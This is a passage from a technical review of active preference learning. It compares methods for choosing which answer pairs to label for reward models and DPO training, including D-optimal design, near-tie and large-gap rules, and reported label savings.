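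The saving was measured by how well the preference model fits people's choices. Melo and colleagues did not use that model to tune a language model, so the saving may not carry over to tuning a language model to give better answers.

Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from ensemble disagreement on the same kinds of summary. Redundant batches are unlikely to fully explain this result, because Gleave and Irving chose each comparison from 16 random candidates, which already limits repetition. The BAL-PM study also used a different ensemble, so comparing the two studies does not show how much of BAL-PM's success comes from its entropy term. The comparison between BAL-PM and ordinary BALD is better evidence of that term's effect.

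### Fisher information and the D-optimal criterion

Classical statistics has a way to score a whole batch without listing its possible labels. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, later published as *Active Reward Modeling*, apply it to the last layer of a reward model. There the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in APO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the Fisher information of a batch is

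$$F=\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}p_i(1-p_i)\,v_iv_i^\top$$

where v_i is the difference between the features of the two answers in pair i, and p_i is the current model's estimate of the chance that the first answer wins. This is APO's matrix H, summed over one batch and without the term λI. A comparison adds the most when the feature difference is large and the label is hard to predict. These two conditions pull against each other, because answers with very different features often have very different rewards.

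With many labels, the inverse of F approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. Statisticians have several ways to reduce that matrix to a single number, each named by a letter:

- D-optimal designs minimise its determinant, and so the volume of the region of plausible weights.
- A-optimal designs minimise its trace, which is the sum of the variances of the weights.
- G-optimal designs minimise the variance of predictions for specified inputs.

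Shen and colleagues choose the D-optimal criterion because it doesn't require deciding in advance which predictions matter or inverting F. Minimising the determinant of F's inverse is the same as maximising the determinant of F.

The determinant penalises repetition. Suppose there are two features, every feature difference has length 1, and the model gives every pair a probability of 0.5. Each comparison then adds 0.25 to F in its own direction. Adding 1 in both directions, to represent prior knowledge, keeps the determinant above zero. Ten comparisons in a single direction give a determinant of (1 + 2.5) × 1 = 3.5, while five in each of two perpendicular directions give (1 + 1.25)² ≈ 5.06. Each comparison has the same score on its own, so a rule that ranks single pairs does not favour the balanced batch.

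This criterion is closely related to BALD. If the uncertainty about the weights has a normal distribution, its entropy is half the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, plus a constant. Maximising the determinant of F therefore also maximises the information gained, which is about 0.90 bits for the repetitive batch in the example and 1.17 bits for the balanced one. For a single pair, the gain is

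$$\tfrac12\log_2\big(1+p(1-p)\,w^2\big)$$

where w is the width that APO maximises, so the D-optimal criterion also takes account of how predictable the label is. Unlike the joint score of a ten-member ensemble, the information gain has no ceiling at 3.3 bits.

The basic version sums the Fisher information over only the new batch. A past-aware version also includes comparisons that labellers have already judged, so that the new batch covers directions the earlier data did not cover.

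### A shortcut that lets repetition back in

Finding the batch with the largest determinant is infeasible when there are thousands of candidates. Shen and colleagues give each candidate a weight, start with all the weights at 1, and calculate how quickly the determinant would fall if they reduced each weight slightly. They then label the pairs with the largest effect. This amounts to ranking every pair by

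$$p_i(1-p_i)\,v_i^\top M^{-1}v_i$$

where M is the Fisher information of all the candidates together (plus that of past data in the past-aware version).

The shortcut is fast but ranks pairs one at a time. If the pool contains 100 near-tied copies of a comparison and nothing else in that direction, each copy scores 1/100. With two copies, each scores 1/2. The ranking therefore favours rare kinds of comparison, which helps to spread out the batch but can also favour pairs that are rare for an unhelpful reason, such as a garbled answer. Identical pairs still have identical scores, and choosing one copy doesn't lower the score of the next. A greedy search that updated the determinant after every choice would account for repetition within the batch, but it would take more computation.

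### The benchmark of eight scoring methods

Shen and colleagues compared eight methods for selecting a batch:

| Method | What it selects |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | Pairs that add the most Fisher information |
| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, taking account of earlier comparisons |
| Design matrix | Widely spread feature differences, ignoring the predicted probabilities |
| Entropy | Pairs with a predicted probability closest to 0.5 |
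| Maximum difference | Pairs with the largest predicted reward difference |
| Coreset | A small set that should give nearly the same fit as the whole pool |
| BatchBALD | Pairs with the highest joint information |
| Random selection | Pairs chosen without using the model |

Shen and colleagues ran experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets with three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The learned reward model was a small network trained on fixed embeddings. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, took 20,000 of the possible pairs as candidates, and let each method select between 125 and 1,000 of them. An existing reward model supplied the labels and the ground truth for evaluation. Shen and colleagues tested how well the learned rewards ranked 500 new answers to each test prompt, and how good the top-ranked answer was.

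The two D-optimal methods performed best on both datasets and varied less between the five runs. Shen and colleagues report learning curves but not a percentage of labels saved, so the size of the advantage is hard to compare with the savings from other methods. They also did not tune a language model with the learned rewards.

The D-optimal methods worked better with smaller batches, while the other methods showed no clear trend. This is consistent with the shortcut's weakness, because a small batch leaves less room for repetition before the next update. Shen and colleagues recommend small batches with frequent updates, since retraining the small reward network took only a few minutes. That advice is less practical if retraining involves the language model.

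The benchmark is a harsh test of BatchBALD, since its smallest batch was three times the largest in Kirsch and colleagues' digit experiments. Shen and colleagues suggest instead that BatchBALD did worse because it needs a prior over all the network's weights, whereas the D-optimal methods fit the lower layers in the ordinary way and consider uncertainty only in the last one. They also suspect that language-model embeddings are already close to features in which the reward is linear. If so, the D-optimal methods may do less well when the embeddings omit something that labellers care about.

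Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts generally improved results for all the methods, and helped the entropy method most. The simulated labeller can make these comparisons easily because it scores every answer on one scale. A person may find it much harder to say whether a good poem is better than a good bug fix, so the gain might not carry over to human labels.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* reports a separate test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with batches of 50 comparisons and results averaged over 50 runs. Its D-optimal design learned quickly at first but then improved little. The entropy method started more slowly but eventually did about as well as the paper's own method, which was the most accurate overall. The D-optimal design in this test never used the labels it collected, so it resembles the design-matrix method more than the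 D-optimal methods of Shen and colleagues, which update their predicted probabilities after each batch. Those probabilities affect the criterion only through p(1 − p), which is the same for 0.1 and 0.9, so even the updated criterion does not depend on which answer is predicted to win.

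## Wide interval, near-tie or large quality gap

APO picks the pair with the widest interval for the reward difference, on the view that labels are most useful where the model is most uncertain. Two research groups questioned this view in 2026 papers and reached opposite conclusions. Zhao and Jun, in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, label near-ties, because those are the preferences a reward model still cannot predict. Melikidze and colleagues label pairs with a large quality gap, because a language model learns more from a clear contrast. The two groups disagree mostly because they want the labels for different purposes.

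### Intervals that still include zero

Zhao and Jun start with a fixed set of prompts, each with two answers, and want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair. Like Das and colleagues, they assume that rewards are linear in known features. The reward difference for a pair is then vᵀθ*, where v is the feature difference and θ* is the vector of true weights. The sign of this difference shows which answer is better.

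An interval for this difference shows which answer is better once it excludes zero. If it runs from 0.5 to 5.5, the first answer is better, and further labels would only measure by how much. An interval from −0.4 to 0.8 is much narrower but includes zero, so either answer could be better. A rule based only on width would select the first pair for labelling, whereas Zhao and Jun would select the second.

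Their greedy rule measures how far an interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero, which they call the remaining uncertainty. If D is half the interval's width and vᵀθ̂ is the estimated difference, this is

$$\text{RU}(v) = D(v) - |v^\top\hat\theta|$$

The rule labels the pair with the largest value. The four answers A to D from the Thompson sampling example illustrate the difference from choosing by width. Here D is one standard deviation of the ensemble members' reward differences:

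| Pair | Estimated difference | Interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.07 | −0.94 to 1.07 | 0.94 |
| C against D | 1.83 | −0.12 to 3.78 | 0.12 |
| A against D | 2.57 | 0.12 to 5.02 | −0.12 |

The interval for A against D is the widest, but it lies just above zero, so the greedy rule chooses A against B. If the intervals span two standard deviations instead of one, all three include zero, and the rule chooses A against D because it is the most uncertain. The rule therefore behaves much like APO early on, when intervals are wide, and favours near-ties as they shrink.

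Uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference, so it uses only the second term of the formula. It would keep choosing a pair with an estimated difference of 0.05 and a half-width of 0.01, even though the interval already shows which answer is better. The greedy rule would not choose that pair.

### The design objective and its label bound

Zhao and Jun also derive the best way to divide labels among the pairs if the true weights were known. The model gets a pair right if its error on the reward difference is smaller than the difference itself. The error is at most proportional to the pair's width, so what matters is the ratio of width to difference. The best allocation makes the worst such ratio as small as possible:

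$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda \max_v \frac{\lVert v\rVert_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{|v^\top\theta^*|}, \qquad H(\lambda)=\sum_v \lambda_v\,\dot\sigma(v^\top\theta^*)\,vv^\top$$

Here λ_v is the share of labels given to pair v. G-optimal design also minimises the largest width, but its objective has no denominator, so it measures every pair to the same precision, even when the winner is obvious.

The true weights are unknown, so their algorithm approximates this allocation in stages:

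1. Spread some warm-up labels over the pairs by G-optimal design, and fit a first estimate of the weights.
2. Use the current estimate to allocate enough labels to measure every unresolved pair to within a precision ε.
3. Drop the pairs with an estimated difference larger than ε, halve ε, and return to step 2 until no pairs are left.
4. Collect fresh labels for all the comparisons chosen in step 2, and fit the final model to the fresh labels only.

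The last step roughly doubles the resources needed, but it is included because the confidence bound in the proof fails if earlier labels influence the choice of later comparisons.

With high probability, the final model predicts every pair correctly, and the leading term in the number of labels is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda\max_v \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{|v^\top\theta^*|^2}$$

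up to logarithms. This quantity is small when most answers are clearly better or worse than their rivals and large when there are many close calls in different directions. The guarantees for AE-Borda and APO do not improve on easy problems in this way. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that is reliable on all such problems. Their leading term exceeds it by a factor that depends on the largest reward difference, about 13 if differences can reach 4.6, apart from constants and logarithms.

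The other terms in the bound are less favourable. In a test with 100 pairs and 15 features, the warm-up formula would require more than 6 million labels to keep the failure probability at 5%, while the practical version used 75.

A simple case shows how much the location of an interval can matter. Suppose there are d pairs, each with a feature of its own, so that a label on one reveals nothing about the others. The reward difference is 1 for all of them except one, where it is a small number ε. A rule that looks only at width labels all pairs about equally often, so every pair gets as many labels as the hardest one needs. The greedy rule stops labelling each pair once its interval excludes zero. Ignoring logarithms, the totals are of order

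$$\frac{d}{\epsilon^2} \quad\text{for width alone, and}\quad d+\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\quad\text{for the greedy rule.}$$

With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the comparison is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants. But half of those 200 labels go to a single pair on which labellers split 52.5% to 47.5%. If a developer did not care which response wins that pair, either rule could stop after about 100 labels, so the fifty-fold saving exists only when the goal is to get every preference right.

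### Tests of the near-tie rules

The greedy rule performed best in the test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data described earlier, against five other methods, including APO. Zhao and Jun trained only a linear reward head on frozen embeddings from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They attribute the result to the two terms in the formula for remaining uncertainty. The width term resembles the D-optimal criterion, which performed well early in the test, and the difference term is the basis of uncertainty sampling, which performed well late in the test.

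They also checked whether the reward models choose good answers. For each of 1,000 new prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers, the trained reward head picked one, and two larger reward models judged the choice. The greedy rule scored higher on average than all five alternatives under both judges and at three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was fairly small, and some confidence intervals included zero. The result still suggests that resolving near-ties can help pick the best answer as well as rank all of them.

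This dataset has one fixed label per pair, so the experiment could not show how many labels the rule would use on a near-tie if several labellers could judge the same pair.

The test with 100 pairs used synthetic preferences and the design algorithm. Sixty pairs had reward differences above 0.6. The other forty had reward differences below 0.1 and feature differences that pointed in largely the same direction. Zhao and Jun counted a pair as resolved when the estimated difference exceeded the estimated uncertainty. The algorithm had resolved more pairs than any of the five alternatives after about 10,000 labels, and again after 20,000. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it concentrated on the forty hard pairs and learned little about other directions. The algorithm directly targets the number of resolved pairs, so the test favours it. The test also does not measure how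 often the predictions were right.

Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on the labels, and they leave open how a better reward model affects the final result. The argument for large quality gaps starts from that result.

### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, so weak examples usually make a strong model worse. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that preference training can improve a model even when both answers in a pair are worse than its own, if one is better than the other in some informative way. On this hypothesis, the difference in quality, or delta, gives the direction of improvement.

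In one of their experiments, the goal was simply to use more bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 per answer on average:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, between two answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

A preference pair indicates the direction in which the model should change, but not how far. DPO overshot, pushing the model far beyond both answers in the training pair until it turned almost every word into a heading.

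They then tested the idea on general ability. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The larger model's answer always counted as the winner, so no judge was needed. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although Qwen 2.5 3B itself averages only 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which rely on much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0.

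To test how the size of the quality gap affects training, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The quality of the winning answers also mattered, but made little difference once they were as good as those of the model being trained. Two datasets made the model worse, and both paired winning answers from a 72B model with losing answers from a 32B or 14B model. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was lowering the probability of losing answers that were much better than the model could write.

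They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. The student and its two teachers are represented as directions, and the accuracy of each depends on its angle to the correct direction. Training moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker one's. If the teachers' cosine similarities to the correct direction are 0.3 and 0.1, this difference has a component of 0.2 along the correct direction, even though both teachers are poor. The rest of the difference is error, but in high dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to the student's own errors and rarely reinforces them.

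### DRTS and DeltaUCB

The pairs of Geng and colleagues have a built-in gap, and nothing is learned about individual answers. Melikidze and colleagues instead use a reward ensemble to look for large gaps among many candidates. Their summary for ICML 2026 gives the reason in plain terms: clear quality differences can provide a stronger learning signal than two very similar answers. They propose two rules:

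- **Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS)** draws a plausible score for every answer and takes the highest. It then draws a second set of scores and takes the lowest.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the largest possible reward difference, which is the upper bound of one answer minus the lower bound of the other.

DRTS draws each answer's score uniformly between that answer's own bounds. The DRTS paper's version of double Thompson sampling draws scores the same way and picks the highest-scoring answer both times. Dwaracherla and colleagues draw a whole ensemble member instead of separate scores.

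For the four answers, bounds of one sample standard deviation are:

| Answer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.03 | 2.04 |
| B | 0.96 | 1.97 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | −2.98 | 0.92 |

DeltaUCB compares A with D, which could differ by as much as 2.04 + 2.98 = 5.02. In DRTS, the highest draw is always A or B, because even B's lower bound is above D's upper bound. The lowest draw is always C or D. DRTS compares A with D about 55% of the time and B with D about 42%. In the remaining 3%, the second answer is C.

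A rule that chooses by width also picks A against D here, but for a different reason. If the ensemble were certain that D's reward was −1.03, A against B would have the widest interval, but DeltaUCB would still choose A against D. The greedy rule of Zhao and Jun rejects A against D at this level of confidence because the winner is already clear, whereas Melikidze and colleagues consider the pair good training material for that same reason.

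### The ActiveUltraFeedback experiment

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules for choosing which pair of answers to label, using about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and labelling one pair per prompt. Thirty models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters wrote the answers. A Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The answer with the higher average score in each pair won.

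They tested each finished dataset in two ways. First, they used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the starting model Geng and colleagues also used, and measured the average gain on GSM8K, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows exact instructions), TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. Second, they trained a separate reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. The starting scores were 0.506 and 0.290, respectively.

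| Rule | Winner's score | Loser's score | Benchmark gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback heuristic | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
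| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The UltraFeedback heuristic has a judge score four random answers and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin has the judge score all thirty answers and pairs the best with the worst, so it is too expensive for most projects. MaxMinLCB uses lower bounds on each answer's chance of beating each of the others. It picks the answer whose smallest bound is highest and pairs it with the answer against which it has that bound. DeltaQwen uses the fixed pairing of Geng and colleagues, here between answers from Qwen 3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

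Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers, as intended, but the winner scored only 0.27 points more than the loser on average, and DPO learned less from these pairs than from random ones. Infomax failed because even its winning answers were mediocre. It kept selecting small, older models, whose quality is erratic and therefore hard to predict.

Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen by random selection, the UltraFeedback heuristic or any of the three older bandit rules. DRTS also beat random selection on three other prompt collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts, where it gained 0.088 to 0.107 and random selection gained 0.033 to 0.052.

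The selection methods differed less in reward modelling. Infomax scored slightly higher than random selection on RewardBench 2, but Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset. Because random selection did well, they think variety may matter more for a reward model than a large quality gap.

Some of the reported gains are probably too high, because Melikidze and colleagues chose each active rule's settings from a grid of 12 combinations using results on the same benchmarks. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average benchmark gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random selection. On RewardBench 2, however, the averages were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single result for random selection. The evidence that large gaps help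 is therefore much stronger for DPO than for reward models. Double Thompson sampling and infomax had the same tuning, which makes their poor DPO results more convincing.

The large gaps came mostly from the variety of models writing the answers. In a separate run with all thirty models, DRTS gained 0.112. The gain fell to 0.017 with only the fifteen largest and to 0.073 with only the fifteen smallest. Five of the largest and five of the smallest together gave 0.090, most of the full gain with a third of the models. Sampling all candidates from one strong model may produce few gaps of this size.

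### Dependence on the training algorithm

Melikidze and colleagues repeated the benchmark tests with two alternatives to DPO. IPO optimises the win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO compares the two answers' probabilities after adjusting for length.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
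| Infomax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

DRTS had the highest average with IPO and tied with the UltraFeedback heuristic for the highest with SimPO, but in both cases its lead over random selection was much smaller than with DPO. With SimPO the lead was 0.015, as large as the standard deviation between seeds in a separate SimPO stability test. With IPO, double Thompson sampling was no longer worse than random selection. Training with IPO on infomax's pairs left the model able to solve almost no GSM8K problems.

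Random pairs with SimPO also gave a larger gain than DRTS pairs with DPO, so changing the training algorithm raised the average more than changing the selection rule. But AlpacaEval 2 dominates these averages. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS with DPO gained more, about 0.083 compared with about 0.057 for random selection with SimPO. Pairs with large quality gaps seem to correct a weakness that is most severe in DPO, and they let the other algorithms reach a good result with fewer labels.

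DeltaQwen had the best DPO result and needs no labels, which weakens the case for methods that do. Its advantage over DRTS came from AlpacaEval 2, and it did worse than random selection with both IPO and SimPO. Its reward model was by far the worst. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since every comparison involves the same two models. A reward model can predict the preferred answer in every pair by recognising which model wrote it, which doesn't help it judge answers from other sources. The pairing also assumes a family of models in which the larger one is reliably better at the task. That may not hold in a specialised field, where DRTS has a clear advantage because it can learn which answers are good.

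### Near-ties against large gaps

The case for near-ties is strongest when a reward model must predict every preference. A label on a pair with an obvious winner mostly confirms what the model already predicts, while predictions for close pairs are still uncertain. But labels on close pairs are noisy. If labellers split 55:45 on a pair and no other comparisons help to estimate the preference, it takes about 270 labels for the expected result to show which response is preferred at one-sided 95% confidence. Roughly half of samples that size would still fall short of that level by chance. A pair with a 75:25 split needs only about 11 labels to meet the same standard.

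Near-ties take fewer labels to settle when many pairs depend on the same features, because each label then gives information about all of them. Even so, choosing the wrong answer loses little reward, since a 55:45 split corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2.

Noise matters more when training a language model. Almost half the labels on a 55:45 pair push the model towards the answer that fewer people prefer. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a reward model scores the winner no higher than the loser in 20% to 30% of pairs in popular preference datasets. Filtering out these pairs and those with small gaps improved results across models and benchmarks. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), pairs with small gaps led to slower training and weaker results. They can also make both answers less probable, which Geng and colleagues observed on their two harmful datasets.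 But the 2026 paper warns against simply discarding hard pairs, and cites earlier work in which discarding them made DPO worse on tests of truthfulness.

There is also an argument for small gaps in training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) points out that DPO's gradient is stronger when the gap between the two implied rewards is small. This implied gap measures what the language model has already learned. The case for large gaps concerns the quality gap, which is how much better a judge finds one answer. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that when the reference copy is the starting model, the implied gap is zero for every pair at first, however large the quality gap. On this view, the best training pair has an obvious winner that the language model does not yet favour. DRTS can find such pairs because its estimates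 come from a separate reward model.

A larger gap is not always better. MaxMin had wider gaps than DRTS but a smaller DPO gain, and DeltaQwen did best with DPO on gaps of about 1.6 points. Requiring a large gap also discards data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the minimum gap from one point to five cut the number of usable pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the quality of the winning answer and the quality gap separately. It found that better winning answers raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed the same, and concludes that DPO works mainly by teaching the model what good answers look like. That alone makes the results from double Thompson sampling difficult to explain, because it produced better winning answers than DRTS but a much worse trained model. Together, the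 results suggest that DPO needs a good winning answer and a clearly weaker losing one.

Other differences between the two answers may also matter. *DCRM* (2025) divides the reward gap by a measure of how far apart the answers are in wording and probability, on the premise that training works best when quality accounts for most of the difference. An answer from a tiny model may be worse than one from a large model but also shorter or differently formatted, and DPO cannot isolate which of these features led to the preference. The model that learned to put headings everywhere is an extreme example of this problem.

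A developer could pay for labels on pairs whose preferences the reward model cannot yet predict, then train the language model on different pairs, with clear contrasts, that the reward model labels itself. AERO already does something similar by labelling its most confident pairs itself. It is unknown whether near-ties are the best pairs to pay to label in such a system. Zhao and Jun did not test DRTS or DeltaUCB, and Melikidze and colleagues did not test a rule that selects pairs whose intervals include zero.

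## How many labels active selection saves

To compute a label saving, fix a level of performance, count the labels that each method needs to reach it, and divide:

$$s(w)=\frac{N_{\text{baseline}}(w)}{N_{\text{active}}(w)}$$

Here w is the chosen level. A saving of 2 means active selection needs half as many labels as the baseline, and a value below 1 means it needs more. Some papers instead give the percentage reduction in labels, which can make similar results look different. A cut of 33% is a 1.5-fold saving, 68% is about 3.1-fold, and 90% is tenfold.

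### Why one method can have several savings

The ratio usually changes with the level of performance. Suppose two methods have these (invented) learning curves:

| Win rate | Labels, random selection | Labels, active selection | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2-fold |
| 65% | 12,000 | 3,000 | 4-fold |
| 67% | 60,000 | 6,000 | 10-fold |
| 68% | Never reached | 10,000 | Undefined |

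A paper could truthfully report any of the first three figures. The saving also depends on how fast performance improves as labels are added. Suppose the error rate after n labels is proportional to n^(−b), and active selection makes it 10% lower at every n. Active selection then reaches the same error rate with fewer labels by a factor of 0.9^(−1/b), which is 1.2 for b = 0.5, 2.9 for b = 0.1 and 8.2 for b = 0.05. The same improvement in quality therefore saves a much larger share of labels when extra labels help little.

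The baseline matters as much as the level. If the active method also trains the language model online, its saving over offline training is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{N_{\text{offline}}}{N_{\text{active}}}=\frac{N_{\text{offline}}}{N_{\text{online}}}\times\frac{N_{\text{online}}}{N_{\text{active}}}$$

Only the second factor measures the saving from the choice of pairs. The tenfold saving of Asghari and colleagues is the product of both factors, so the choice of pairs could, for example, account for a twofold saving or a fivefold one.

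Labels from software can also change the result. When people split 55:45 between two answers, it might take hundreds of their labels to establish which one they prefer, but a simulator that always prefers the higher-scoring answer settles it with one. High accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee useful labels. Melikidze and colleagues tried a Skywork reward model as the labeller because it scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, against 0.744 for their AI judge. They kept the judge because models trained on the reward model's labels were significantly worse in early experiments. In a separate check, the judge agreed with human annotations 62.7% of the time, near the low end of the agreement between people in typical preference datasets.

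The number of labels saved can depend on how performance is measured, even with the same prompts and answers. In the same study, well-chosen pairs reduced the labels needed by a factor of at least six for DPO training but only about 1.5 for reward models.

The number of labels saved also depends on whether a label means a score or a pair. To produce 60,000 pairs, the UltraFeedback heuristic needs 240,000 scores, while random selection needs 120,000.

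### The main claims compared

| Study | Selection rule | Label source | Baseline | Measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Double Thompson sampling | Simulator built on Gemini Pro | Random pairs, fixed language model | Win rate, best of 100 | About 10-fold |
| Asghari and colleagues | Infomax, with online training | Simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Offline RLHF | Win rate | More than 10-fold |
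| Liu and colleagues | Thompson sampling and variance (SEA) | Reward model | Random pairs, online training | Win rate | 2- to 5-fold |
| Singhal and colleagues | Vote entropy (AERO) | Reward model | Random pairs, online DPO | AlpacaEval | At least 2-fold |
| Melikidze and colleagues | DRTS and DeltaUCB | AI judge | Random pairs from 30 models | Benchmarks after DPO | At least 6-fold |
| Melo and colleagues | BALD plus prompt entropy (BAL-PM) | Existing human labels | Random items from a pool | Fit to human choices | 1.5- to 3.1-fold |
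| Das and colleagues | Widest confidence band (APO) | Sentiment classifier | Random items from a pool | Reward-model accuracy | More than 8-fold |
| Ji and colleagues | Small implied reward gap, with pseudo-labels (ADPO) | Existing dataset labels | DPO on every label | Benchmark average | 1.8- to 3.9-fold |
| Mehta and colleagues | Largest gap in Borda bounds | GPT-4o-mini | DPO on random prompts | Win rate | Not stated |
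| Gleave and Irving | Ensemble disagreement | Existing human labels | Random items from a pool | Accuracy | None found |
| Oh and colleagues | High entropy, then large implied margin (APL) | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random pairs, online DPO | Win rate | None found |

The figures cannot be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. The largest savings come from studies where simulators, a classifier or an AI judge supplied the labels. The two studies with human labels found savings ranging from none to about threefold. But those two also limited the selection rule to already collected pairs, which may hide part of the benefit. Because label source and freedom of choice vary together, their effects cannot be separated from this table.

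Most positive results come from the method's designers, who in several cases tuned it on the same measure they report. Independent tests are rarer and have supported SEA but not APL.

Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work reported two- to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts. That matches much of the table, but the 2024 study by several of the same researchers had already reported a tenfold saving.

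### The rule that failed to beat random selection

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues introduced APL in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). In the version that Oh and colleagues tested, each round has two stages of selection:

1. The current language model writes M answers to each prompt in a batch. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which it estimates as

$$H(x)\approx-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big)$$

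2. Among the answers to these prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest difference between the rewards that DPO implies.

Neither stage measures epistemic uncertainty about preferences. High entropy means the language model could write many different answers. A request for a poem will have high entropy even if the model can predict exactly which poems people like. The formula also adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so long answers raise the score. If every token is equally unpredictable, a prompt that calls for 200-token answers scores ten times as high as one that calls for 20-token answers.

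The second stage picks pairs for which the model already implies a large margin between the two answers, whereas ADPO requests labels when the margin is small. A large margin is useful if the model is wrong, because the label then produces a large correction. With a margin of 3, the model gives the higher-scoring answer a 95% chance of being preferred, so a label that agrees has a gradient weight of 0.05 and one that disagrees has a weight of 0.95. If a quarter of the labels disagree, the average weight is about 0.28, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no margin. The second stage can still gain from choosing answers that differ more in content, but it does not target what the model has yet to learn. At the start of training, all the margins are zero, so it has no basis for choosing pairs.

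### Models, judges and win rates

Oh and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on preferred answers, then ran 625 steps of online DPO with low-rank adapters. The prompts came from three sets of 10,000 examples, two from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and one from UltraFeedback for general instruction following.

The experiments used labellers chosen to differ in quality. DeBERTa-v3-large is a weak reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B a strong one, and Beaver-7B specialises in safety. GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions supplied labels in other runs. In each run, the same labeller also judged the final model against the fine-tuned model that training had started from.

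The table gives average win rates in percent over three seeds, with random selection first and APL second:

| Prompts | Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9 / 75.9 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | 73.7 / 96.5 | 97.9 / 96.7 | 78.9 / 97.4 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |
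| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | 96.1 / 91.5 | 89.0 / 87.7 | 92.9 / 81.6 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | 92.5 / 72.0 | 62.3 / 64.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | 80.7 / 43.9 | 74.3 / 63.1 | 77.3 / 62.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | 45.9 / 53.4 | 42.6 / 61.5 | 53.0 / 56.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B was tested only on UltraFeedback, with GPT-5 family models as judges. Random selection achieved win rates against the starting model of 54.7% with GPT-5, 58.1% with the mini version and 53.4% with nano. APL achieved 49.0%, 51.6% and 49.1%, so it did not beat the starting model under two of the three judges.

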